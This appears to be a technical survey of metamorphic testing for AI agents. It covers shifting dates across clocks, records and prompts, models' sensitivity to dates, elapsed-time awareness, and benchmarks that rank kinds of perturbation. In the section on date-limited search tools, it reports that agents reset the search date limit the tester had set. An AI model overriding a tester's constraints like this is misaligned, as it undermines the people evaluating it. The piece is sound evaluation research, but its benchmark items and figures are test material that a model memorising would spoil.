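| Weekdays | Payment due on Friday 13 March 2026 | 365 days later: Saturday 13 March 2027 | The due date is no longer a working day |
| Month ends | INV-17 dated 1 March 2026, due at the end of that month | 364 days later: dated 28 February 2027 | The rule gives the company no days to pay instead of 30 |
| Leap days | Records dated 28 and 29 February 2028 | "One year later": both become 28 February 2029 | The verifier can't reverse the shift |
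| Holidays | Payment due on Friday 6 March 2026 | 28 days later: 3 April 2026, Good Friday | Many banks are closed |
| Daylight saving | Ticket booked at 11:30 on 28 February 2026, cancelled at 12:00 on 1 March | 28 days later: 28 and 29 March | In most of Europe the gap shrinks from 24½ hours to 23½, so a 24-hour limit now allows the cancellation |

For tasks set in 2026, a shift of 11 years (4,018 days, or 574 weeks) avoids most of these problems. The calendars for 2026 and 2037 are the same, and Easter falls on 5 April in both years. But a model has probably seen few documents dated 2037, which could affect its behaviour in other ways. A simpler solution is to shift by 364 days, recompute each correct outcome from the rules, and drop any task where the new outcome isn't the old one moved by 364 days.

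*RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset of real conversations with an AI companion, applies joint shifts of this kind. It moves all of each person's dates by one offset of 60 to 359 days, forwards or backwards, and keeps the time of day. This preserves the gaps between conversations, but it preserves weekdays only for people whose offset is a multiple of seven. Nobody outside the project can tell who those people are, so the data can't support any claim about weekends.

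### Every place that holds a date

A joint shift works only if it moves every date, including the least obvious ones. The table shows what can happen if a tester shifts the Northwind task 364 days later but forgets to change the date in one place.

| Place | Effect of leaving the old date |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The model reads one date there and gets another from the clock |
| System clock | The software puts the old date on the payment |
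| File times | The invoice's PDF seems to be a year older than the invoice |
| Records | A missed field, such as the end of the discount, turns a valid offer into an expired one |
| Tool results | A search returns exchange rates or news from the wrong year |
| Verifier | A correct payment fails because the stored answer has the old date |

An instruction that names a date or a month needs the same care. Dates can also appear in file names such as "northwind-march" and in free text, where they are easy to miss.

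A single inconsistent label can have a large effect. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two versions of a Wikipedia page, one labelled as collected on the day of the question and the other a day later. Swapping the labels without changing the text lowered the share of answers that matched the later version by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points across five open-weight models and 595 pages. Two models accessed through an API showed only small effects. A collection date records when someone saved a page, which may be long after its contents changed, so the models were relying on weak evidence. A tester who missed one such field in a joint shift could cause the same confusion and mistake it for a fault in the agent.

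### Dates in system prompts

A date is easiest to overlook in the system prompt, where the tester may never see it. Many models come with a chat template, code that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Some templates insert today's date, so the same test sends a slightly different prompt each day. Two studies from 2026 measured the effect on questions whose answers don't depend on the date.

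*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, SmolLM3-3B, Granite-3.3-8B, Mistral-Small-24B and gpt-oss-20B. Each model answered 96 items from each of four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school maths, following instructions and writing Python code, under nine dates between 2024 and 2026. The models always chose the most probable next word, and running the baseline date again reproduced every answer, so any difference in answers between two dates came from the date.

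Switching between two dates changed a median of 6.6 percent of items from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy moved by a median of 2.3 points because most of the changes cancelled out. On 96 items, that is roughly four correct answers lost and two gained. The average share of changed items ranged from 2.7 percent for Mistral to 15.9 percent for SmolLM3. Moving the date by a single day changed 4.3 percent of items, about as many as changing how many prompts the computer processed at once did.

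Zahran and colleagues found that none of the dates they scored between 2024 and 2026 lowered any model's accuracy significantly below its baseline. They then searched for harmful dates in any year and found one in the year 3846 that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on general knowledge by 36.5 points. The Llama models mostly reacted to such dates by refusing to answer. The distant year alone doesn't explain the drop, because when the day was fixed at 14 July, no year lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on general knowledge or maths by more than 5.2 points.

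In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models with every date in 2024: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-Next-80B, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS (20B and 120B). The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's results on its best and worst dates.

| Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, three datasets | 2.5 | 6.1 (GPT-OSS-120B) |
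| School maths | 7.8 | 14.4 (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| Writing Python code | 4.8 | 7.3 (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) |

The two studies roughly agree, even though these gaps are much larger than the other study's 2.3 points, because these gaps compare the best and worst of 366 dates. If scores varied randomly around an average, those two scores would be about six standard deviations apart. An average gap of 7.8 points in maths would then mean that a typical date moves the score by only 1 or 2 points.

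No date helped models in general. Two models' scores moved in the same direction, relative to their yearly averages, on 51 percent of dates, which is what chance would produce. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.1, a commercial model whose provider adds the date where the user can't see it. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4 points over one week in December 2025.

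Both studies tested single responses to questions, coding problems and similar tasks, not agents. An agent might be more sensitive, because a small difference in its first step can change the steps that follow. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step made its score vary more with the date. But an agent can also recover from a poor first step, so the effect on final states could be smaller.

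If a tester does the source runs of a metamorphic test on Monday and the follow-up runs on Tuesday, the date will differ between them even if the tester meant to change only a file name. Zahran and colleagues checked eleven widely used evaluation programs and found that none fixes the date by default. A tester should therefore set the date explicitly where possible, and otherwise alternate source and follow-up runs on the same day.

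### Agents and elapsed time

An agent should notice how much time has passed when earlier information may be out of date. Suppose a user asks for a share price twice. If the second request comes ten seconds after the first, the agent could reasonably repeat its answer, but after an hour it should look up the price again.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with a dataset called TicToc. It has 1,864 conversations, each in three versions that differ only in the time before the user's last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool in each version or answer from what it already had. Cheng and colleagues dropped the 46 percent of versions on which people were unsure. The score is the average of two rates:

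½ (share of needed calls made + share of unneeded calls avoided).

An agent scores 50 percent if it always calls a tool or never calls one. None of the 18 models tested, including o3, o4-mini and several from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families, scored above 65 percent, even with a timestamp on every message. Without timestamps, the best score was just over 55 percent.

Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not a call was needed. The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, so they may have used the number of messages as a rough measure of time. Reasoning didn't help much, and six Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in fewer than 4 percent of their reasoning traces. A reminder that time had passed had almost no effect, but detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably, and fine-tuning on part of the dataset greatly improved several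 small models. These models are old by late 2026, and the test measures only whether an agent checks again, not the final state.

Relying too heavily on elapsed time is also a fault. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) describes a robot policy that had to repeat a movement a set number of times and then press a button. Multiplying the timestamps in its memory by 1.5, with the images unchanged, cut its success from 47 to 18, and it pressed the button too early in every failure. The policy was evidently timing the task instead of counting repetitions, much like the game policies that attended to the timer in Sonic.

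### An appointment that has passed

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models by changing only the clock. In one example, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, then returns to the same conversation and asks how to plan the evening. The agent's notes contain the instructions to fast and rest beforehand. The agent can read a clock, and the text of the conversation is the same at every date. If the user asks on 5 May, the agent should help them prepare. By 5 June, it should recognise that the appointment date has passed and that nobody has recorded whether the user went.

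In a matched comparison, all 40 responses from the day before the event correctly treated it as upcoming. Thirty days after the event, 17 of the 40 still incorrectly treated it as upcoming. The table combines responses from 30 and 120 days after the event and includes only those where the agent read the clock.

| Model | Responses that still treated the event as upcoming |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 of 24 |
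| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 19 of 23 |
| hy3 | 3 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 |
| Total | 42 of 92 |

A fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never read the clock after the event and made the same mistake in 25 of 26 responses.

The four models that read the clock could work out that the event date had passed. Across the conditions that gave them the time, they wrongly treated the event as upcoming in 120 responses, and in 116 of those their reasoning had stated that the date was past. Putting the current date in the user's message reduced the errors from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. Telling the agent that the event date had passed reduced them from 73 to zero in 123 pairs.

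That last result is less impressive because the added note gives the agent the conclusion it was supposed to reach. The agent could still make a different error with the note. In 102 of 189 responses, it used words associated with having completed the event, although it couldn't know whether the event had been completed. Some of those responses may only have mentioned the possibility.

The requests were synthetic, in Chinese, and all asked for advice about the evening. Another language model judged the answers, though a second judge from a different model family usually agreed. The agents changed no records, so the study measures bad advice rather than wrong final states. But an agent that reads a clock and ignores it could also use an expired discount.

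### Searching in the wrong year

Agents can also assume the wrong year. Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.6-27B as agents, and they give an example from an untrained base model on ToolSandbox, the simulated phone. When asked how many days remained until Christmas, the model searched for the holiday in 2023 and arrived at −823 days. The year was 2026, and the correct answer was 273.

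In the second example, the user wanted a reminder for 5 p.m. the next day. The agent read the clock, which gave the time as 1774511873, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. A tool could have converted this to 26 March 2026, but the agent guessed the date and set the reminder for 25 March, which had already passed.

Two examples don't show how common these errors are, but they show why the clock's date matters. If the clock had been set to 2023, the Christmas search would have found the right holiday and the fault would have stayed hidden. A tester could run the task with everything set in 2023 and again with everything set in 2026. If the agent succeeds only in the 2023 version, that would suggest it assumes a year it knows from training.

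Telling an agent the current date may not stop it from treating an older date as the present. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a Vietnamese benchmark of outdated knowledge, reports that search agents in an earlier study, RT-QA, made this mistake with dates from their search results, even though the system prompt gave the current time.

### Search tools with a date limit

To set a research task in the past, a tester also has to stop the agent's search tool from returning later material. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, gave agents scientific abstracts with half the words removed and asked them to fill the gaps. The agents could search only for web material dated up to a chosen cutoff, set three years before the abstract's publication, at publication or three years after.

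For papers from 2015, GPT-4o's text scored 0.91 to 0.93 for similarity to the original under all three date limits. GPT-3.5-turbo's scored 0.66 to 0.78, and the abstract with its gaps unfilled scored 0.66. Moving the limit earlier isn't an invariance relation, because it can remove information the agent needs. GPT-4o probably lost less because it remembered more. In one example, the search found nothing about an early human species discovered after the date limit, so the agent filled the gaps from its own knowledge, which the limit doesn't restrict.

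The agents also tended to reset the date limit, until Xian and colleagues told them not to. It would be safer to set the limit in the harness, where the agent can't change it.

Even a fixed date limit can let later facts through. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research tasks, applies a limit in each query and then checks every date that comes back, because some sources turn a missing month and day into 1 January. It reports that none of the 8,071 records returned to agents was dated after the limit. A page with an early date can still describe later events if someone has updated it, so *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to check each result for events after the limit.

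### Replaying an incident at 19:05

Company records have the same problem, because a record created before a given moment may contain facts added later. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (Sahu and Arora, 2026) describes a system that rebuilds a simulated company's records as they stood at a chosen time.

In their example, a payments service fails at 18:42. An engineer acknowledges the incident at 18:47 and asks an agent for the incident's status at 19:05. The correct answer is that the incident is acknowledged, with three entries on its timeline and no known cause. The team proposes a fix at 20:10 and resolves the incident at 20:55. A benchmark that stores only the final records would mark the correct answer wrong, because those records show a resolved incident with ten entries and a cause.

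The incident record dates from 18:42 but includes later information, so deleting records created after 19:05 isn't enough. Fixed rules first remove later comments and timeline entries and clear fields such as the time of resolution. A language model then infers the few values that the rules can't recover, such as the status, and rewrites any text that mentions later events. This happens before testing, so every agent sees the same records.

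The clock and the records agree at every moment, which avoids contradictions such as an invoice dated in the future. Each moment also has its own correct answer, so one incident gives many output-changing tests. The records do not change once a run begins, unlike in tests that change them while the agent is working. Sahu and Arora report no success rates for agents and say that checking whether a rebuilt record is faithful remains an open problem.

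### A full joint-shift experiment

None of these experiments shifts the clock, the records and the instruction together and then checks an agent's final state. The airline tasks in τ²-bench would be a good place to start, because they combine bookings, flight dates and time limits.

The tester would need control over every date the agent can see. That rules out live web pages and models whose provider adds a date the tester can't change. An open-weight model with an editable template would be the safest choice. Before running the model, the tester would replay a known solution with its dates shifted and check that the shifted verifier accepts it.

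Each task would then have five versions:

| Version | What a lower success rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| Original dates | (Baseline) |
| Everything 364 days later | The agent depends on particular dates or years |
| Everything 364 days later except the system prompt | The agent trusts the system prompt over the clock and records |
| Only the clock later, with no deadline passed | The agent reacts to an irrelevant change |
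| Only the clock later, with a deadline passed | The agent doesn't check dates before it acts |

The third version is a control for mistakes in the test, since the agent isn't at fault when two dates contradict each other. If success fell in that version but not in the second, earlier failures on shifted tasks might have come from a date that the test writer forgot to shift. The second version would also detect an agent that has memorised the benchmark's dates, but not one that remembers only which booking to cancel.

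Repeating the joint shift with several offsets, such as 28 days, 364 days and 11 years, helps separate the effect of an unfamiliar year from that of a different date. With 200 tasks and five runs per version, a drop of about 3 points would be distinguishable from chance for an agent as variable as GPT-5.5. That many runs would be enough to detect a serious dependence on the date, but probably not an effect as small as those in the system-prompt studies.

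## Which relations expose the most failures

Every relation takes many runs to test, so a tester with a limited budget has to choose among them, ideally picking those that expose the most failures. There are several ways to measure this, and they can rank the relations differently.

### Four ways to count

The table gives made-up results for an agent that always behaves the same way in the same environment.

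| Relation | Follow-up runs | Fall in success (points) | Pairs that disagree (%) | Distinct faults | Faults per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the tools | 100 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Shuffle every list | 100 | 0 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Change the records | 400 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Rename the files | 50 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Merging the tools lowers the success rate the most, but all 30 failures have the same cause, such as a malformed call. Shuffling the lists breaks 20 tasks and fixes 20 others, so it produces the most disagreements but leaves the success rate unchanged. Changing the records exposes the most distinct faults overall, and renaming the files exposes the most per run.

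A company deciding whether to install a software update mainly needs to know how much the success rate falls. A developer looking for bugs has more use for the number of distinct faults, but counting them requires working out why each run failed. Two failures count as one fault if the same repair would fix both.

### Disagreement by chance

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so the count of disagreeing pairs is misleading. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 percent of runs on every task, and a change doesn't affect that rate. The probability that the source run succeeds and the follow-up run fails is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The reverse is equally likely, so 32 percent of pairs disagree.

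That figure assumes the agent has the same success rate on every task. An agent that always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20 also averages 80 percent, but its runs on the same task always have the same outcome. Most agents fall between these two cases, so the tester has to repeat runs to measure how often outcomes differ by chance.

Let pᵢ be the agent's success rate on task i in the original environment and qᵢ its rate in the altered one. The average of pᵢ − qᵢ over all tasks is the fall in success. To correct the disagreement count, the tester runs both versions of each task several times and computes three rates: how often a source run disagrees with a follow-up run, how often two source runs disagree, and how often two follow-up runs disagree. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

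pᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + qᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) = (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

Excess disagreement is the rate at which source and follow-up runs disagree, minus the average of the rates at which two source runs disagree and two follow-up runs disagree. It is zero if the change has no effect and positive if the change affects the task in either direction, so tasks that improve can't cancel out tasks that get worse. If success falls from 80 to 60 percent on every task, source and follow-up runs disagree 44 percent of the time, two source runs 32 percent, and two follow-up runs 48 percent. The excess is 4 percentage points, or 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 drop in success rate. Even with this serious loss, the raw disagreement rate is only 12 points above the 32 percent expected by chance between two source runs.

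Repeating only the source runs takes fewer runs but is less reliable. The rate at which source and follow-up runs disagree, minus the rate at which two source runs disagree, is (pᵢ − qᵢ)(2pᵢ − 1), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the agent's success rates on task i before and after the change. This difference is zero if the agent solves the source task half the time, however much the change harms its performance.

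### Ranking relations on text tasks

The largest comparison of individual relations is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which tested language models on text tasks, without tools or an environment. It applied 36 relations to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Hermes 2 in about 561,000 tests. The tasks were answering questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment and identifying how two named things are related. The table shows how often the models violated some of the relations.

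| Change to the text | Expected answer | Violations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | The same | 10 |
| Different capitalisation | The same | 10 |
| Singular changed to plural, or the reverse | The same | 10 |
| Synonyms | The same | 19 |
| Typing mistakes | The same | 21 |
| Antonyms | Different | 27 |
| Added negation | Different | 27 |
| Keywords removed | Different | 39 |
| The two things swapped in a one-way relation | The opposite relation | 80 |

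The first row measures chance disagreement, because the models received the same text twice. Changing the capitalisation or switching between singular and plural produced no more violations than repeating the text did, although the mix of tasks varied slightly between relations. The violation rate averaged 18 percent over all 36 relations, so chance may account for about half of it.

Relations that expect the answer to change produced the most violations, but not every violation is an error. A man playing a guitar may or may not be performing for an audience, so the correct answer to "he is performing for an audience" is "undecided", and it stays "undecided" when the tester adds "not". Cho and colleagues examined nearly 1,000 violations by hand and judged 62 percent to be real faults.

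Cho and colleagues also repeated every failing test nine more times. The models violated the relation all ten times in 28 percent of cases and at least six times in 62 percent. The researchers conclude that randomness isn't a major concern, but they repeated only tests that had already failed. A consistent violation also doesn't prove that the fault is real. Among false alarms where the tester's change had altered the text too much or too little, 46 percent recurred all ten times, compared with 21 percent of the real faults.

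A tester can also search for a good set of relations instead of ranking them one by one. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) applies this approach to sentiment analysis and summarisation with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The search starts with random groups of relations, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them to make new groups. A group scores well if its relations often change the model's output and use few tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of a run.

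To discourage changes that make the text unreadable, the program multiplies the rate of changed outputs by the similarity between the original and altered texts. In the paper's example, a relation that changes 33 percent of outputs with a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while one that changes 68 percent with a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07.

All four search methods that Hyun and colleagues tried beat random selection. Three kinds of change kept appearing in the best groups: replacing letters with digits, as in "m33t" for "meet", adding random words, and substituting synonyms. But the score is an average over the group, so choosing relations that expose different faults does not raise it. The score also counts every changed output, without subtracting the changes expected by chance.

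Testers can adapt the methods from both studies, but the rankings may not apply to agents. Testers could instead build their set of relations one at a time, always adding the one that exposes the most new faults per run in a pilot.

### AgentRobustBench

Few studies have applied many kinds of change to the same agents. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 kinds to 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks. It tested o4-mini and 20 other models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. Some of the models had been trained further to use tools. Each task needs a single turn, and the benchmark checks the tool call instead of a final state.

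The changes fall into four groups. Observation changes alter the text the agent reads, and action changes add tools to the list. Reward changes add a competing tool with information about cost or speed, and transition changes make the first tool call return an error. The table shows the losses averaged over all 21 models.

| Group | Change | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos in the request | 8 |
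| | Reworded request | 2 |
| | Reworded tool descriptions | Less than 1 |
| | Reworded parameter descriptions | 1 |
| Action | A second tool with the same name, in five versions | 17 |
| | Related tools that don't fit the request | 9 |
| Reward | A competing tool labelled with its cost or speed, in four versions | 31 |
| | An abbreviated copy that becomes the correct tool, in two versions | 55 |
| Transition | Unreadable response | 14 |
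| | Timeout | 15 |
| | Server error | 23 |
| | Response in the wrong format | 30 |
| | Too many requests | 43 |
| | Rejected credentials | 49 |

Models lost an average of 3 points to observation changes, 15 to action changes, 41 to reward changes and 29 to transition changes. The low ranking of observation changes is reliable, because every model lost less than 5 points to them. The two observation changes that reword descriptions in the environment, instead of altering the request, had almost no effect.

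The top of the ranking is much less secure because of how the benchmark scores answers. In one abbreviated variant, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the agent can call "country_info.capital" or a new tool, "cou_info.cap". The benchmark accepts only the new one, although the user has expressed no preference, so choosing the familiar tool is hardly a fault. Without the abbreviated variants, the reward group's average loss is 31 points, about the same as the transition group's. The order reverses for o4-mini, which loses 13 points to the remaining reward changes and 28 to transition changes.

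The two largest transition losses are also doubtful. After an error, the agent gets credit only if it repeats the correct call. Retrying is sensible after a timeout, but if the service has rejected the user's credentials, the agent has good reason to stop and tell the user. An immediate retry is also a poor response to a rate-limit error. Leaving out these two errors reduces the average transition loss to 21 points.

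Another problem affects the action and reward groups. Zhou and colleagues subtract each altered score from a model's score on all 199 tasks, but the reward changes apply to an average of only 116 tasks. If those 116 tasks are harder than the rest, their difficulty accounts for part of the loss. A paired comparison would avoid this by using the same tasks for both scores.

The training results give some evidence that reward changes expose faults that the other two groups do not. A 3-billion-parameter model got 18.8 percent of the reward tasks right after training on ordinary tasks, and 23.0 percent after training on observation and action changes. It got 30.3 percent right after training on an equally large set that also included reward changes. If all three groups exposed the same faults, training on observation and action changes alone should have helped nearly as much.

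The severity of a change can matter as much as its kind. The same model, trained on ordinary tasks, recovered in 47.7 percent of cases with one timeout and in 14.6 percent when the timeout recurred on up to three calls.

### AndroidReality

Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, test agents that complete whole tasks on a simulated phone. They take 116 tasks from an existing benchmark, AndroidWorld, with its verifiers, and apply 24 kinds of change in three groups:

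- State changes alter the screen, for instance with larger text, a dark theme, landscape orientation or a different date format.
- Action changes interfere with what the agent does, by delaying or dropping a tap, freezing the app or returning to the home screen.
- Transition changes insert something unexpected, such as an advertisement, a permission request or a message notification.

Most state changes are invariance relations, because the same buttons remain available in new positions. Most transition changes are path-changing relations, because the agent has to dismiss something first. The step limit probably causes few failures, since each run allows 20 times as many steps as a person needs.

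The eight agents came from the GUI-Owl and UI-TARS families and had 2 to 32 billion parameters. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B had the highest success rate on the original tasks, 67.7 percent, which fell to 43.1 percent with the changes. Liu and colleagues conclude that state changes do the most harm and action changes the least, but the order varies widely between agents. The table gives losses in percentage points.

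| Agent | State | Action | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 25.0 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 13.6 | 19.6 | 26.1 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 3.5 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 34.7 | 39.2 | 36.9 |

The first two agents are different sizes of the same model, and their orders are exactly opposite. Much of this could be chance. Each task had only one altered version, which was run once. The original scores are consistent with 44 tasks for state changes, 28 for action changes and 44 for transition changes, so a single task is worth 2 to 4 points. The groups also contain different tasks. GUI-Owl-1.5-4B solved 55 percent of the original tasks in the state group but only 32 percent in the transition group, so its transition score had less room to fall. For the two UI-TARS agents, the original score is an overall figure from an earlier paper, so it doesn't match any of the three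 groups.

The results for single kinds of change are even less certain. Message notifications cut average success across six agents from 73 to 13 percent, but the individual scores suggest that only five tasks were used to test them. Liu and colleagues singled out message notifications, a compact display and a frozen app because all six agents did worse with them. Selecting changes this way favours those whose losses were large by chance. The dark theme appeared to help GUI-Owl-1.5-8B.

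Liu and colleagues inspected the failed runs and traced most of the failures caused by the 24 changes to four faults. Agents kept tapping where a button used to be, assumed that a dropped tap had worked, followed a pop-up as though it were part of the task, or dismissed a pop-up correctly but then lost track of the task. A tester who wants only to find these four faults could use far fewer than 24 relations.

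These faults also occur in ordinary runs. Liu and colleagues had the model check for signs of the four faults before each action and try to recover. With this check, GUI-Owl-7B's failures fell from 60 to 50 on the altered tasks and from 44 to 35 on the original ones.

### One table for all families

The next table gives results for the main families of relation. Losses are in percentage points of success or accuracy unless noted otherwise.

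| Change | Study | Models | Kind of relation | Loss | Filtered for difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder or nest a tool's arguments | *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* | Nine open models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma) | Invariance | At most 4 | No |
| Merge all tools into one | *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* | The same nine | Invariance | Median 17; 79 for Gemma-4-12B | No |
| Require extra calls, in three versions | *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* | Qwen3-4B | Path-changing | 0, 49 and 70 | No |
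| Reformat tools and their output | Rabanser and colleagues | GPT-5.5 on τ-bench | Invariance | 6 | No |
| Rename code consistently | Drăgoi | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5.1-codex | Invariance | None detected | No |
| Supply patient records as CSV, not plain text | *Not as Sweet by Another Name* | GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Long | Invariance | 25 | No |
| Add clutter to a workspace | *DuMateBench* | Claude Opus 4.8 in five harnesses | Distractors, some possibly ambiguous | 2 to 20 points of score | No |
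| Change the date in the system prompt | Zahran and colleagues | Six open models, including Llama-3.1-8B | Invariance | Median shift of 2, up or down | No |
| Move the clock past an event | Su and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, hy3 | Output-changing | 42 of 92 answers wrong | No |
| Move a clinic session during the run | *EnvOS* | Claude Opus 5 | Output-changing | 16 of 16 runs failed | Yes, careless scripts had to fail |
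| Block the usual solution | AGNI | GPT-5.5 and six others | Path-changing | 17 to 31 on average | Yes, the old solution had to fail |
| Reword tool and parameter descriptions | *AgentRobustBench* | 21 models, including o4-mini | Invariance | At most 1 on average | No |
| Return an error from the first call | *AgentRobustBench* | The same 21 | Path-changing | 29 on average | No |
| Alter the display | *AndroidReality* | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Invariance | 14 | No |
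| Insert interruptions | *AndroidReality* | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Path-changing | 26 | No |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the tasks, models and harnesses differ. Comparing a 6-point loss on airline bookings with a 25-point loss on patient records gives little evidence about whether reformatting a tool is safer than changing a file type.

Comparing relations within a single study is more useful. In *Action-Space Shaping*, merging tools hurt most models more than relabelling tools did. In *AgentRobustBench*, tool errors lowered every model's performance more than the observation changes did. In *RealGUINoise*, the study of noisy websites and apps, delays, interruptions and loading failures lowered agents' performance more than changes in appearance did.

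### Do harder relations expose more?

These last two orderings support the claim that path-changing relations expose more failures than invariance relations. Neither study filtered its changes by whether they defeated a known solution, so that kind of selection can't explain the difference. *AgentRobustBench* supports the claim even without the two doubtful errors, since the average loss of 21 points is still well above the loss from reworded descriptions.

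AGNI's losses are weaker support because its filter removes harmless changes, which most invariance studies keep. A fair comparison would filter both or neither. If a tester kept only the invariance change that hurt each model most, Gemma-4-12B would lose 79 points when tools were merged, more than the average loss of any model in AGNI.

The schema results also show that path-changing relations don't always expose more failures than invariance relations. On the same tasks, Qwen3-4B lost 41 points when its tools were merged, an invariance relation, but none when it had to look up a code first, a path-changing relation. The other two path-changing schemas lowered the score more than merging did, so the kind of relation alone doesn't determine the loss.

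A larger loss doesn't necessarily mean more faults, either. Path-changing tasks are often harder, which accounts for part of AGNI's losses.

There is almost no evidence from agents comparing output-changing relations with invariance relations on the same tasks. Results also vary among output-changing relations. In *EnvOS*, for example, Claude Opus 5 failed every clinic run but no insurance case. The stronger argument for output-changing relations is that they catch agents that recall an answer instead of looking it up, a failure that invariance relations can miss.

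That advantage doesn't extend to every fault. A near-duplicate distractor, such as a newer invoice that is already paid, also exposes an agent that ignores payment status.

### An experiment to compare them

A direct comparison would run the same agents on the same tasks, in one harness, under each of eight families of relation: renaming, reordering, reformatting, merging tools, adding near-duplicate records, shifting all dates, blocking the usual route and changing the correct outcome. It would need about 200 tasks whose verifiers check the whole final state.

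Choosing the changes is the hardest part, because there is no natural scale for comparing the severity of a renamed file and a disabled button. One solution is to collect real changes from software changelogs and company records, then draw from each family at random. The tester would discard a change only if it made the task impossible or its outcome ambiguous, and would decide this before seeing any model's results, so the sample would include harmless changes as well as damaging ones.

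Each agent would attempt every original task ten times and every altered version five times, for a total of 50 runs per task and 10,000 per agent. If an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on each task, the difference between two families would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a gap of 5 points would be distinguishable from chance on these tasks.

Each agent would then repeat the altered tasks with a plain description of the change, for another 8,000 runs. As with AGNI, the share of lost success that the description restores would help to separate failures to notice or understand the change from failures caused by harder tasks. People who don't know which relation produced a failure would label its cause, so the tester could count distinct faults as well as measure the fall in success.

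The claim about harder relations would hold if path-changing and output-changing relations caused larger recoverable losses for most agents. If they exposed more distinct faults without causing larger losses, they would still be the better choice for finding bugs. The ranking of relation families might also vary between agents, as it did in *AndroidReality*. In that case, a tester would do better to run a small pilot of every family on each new agent.
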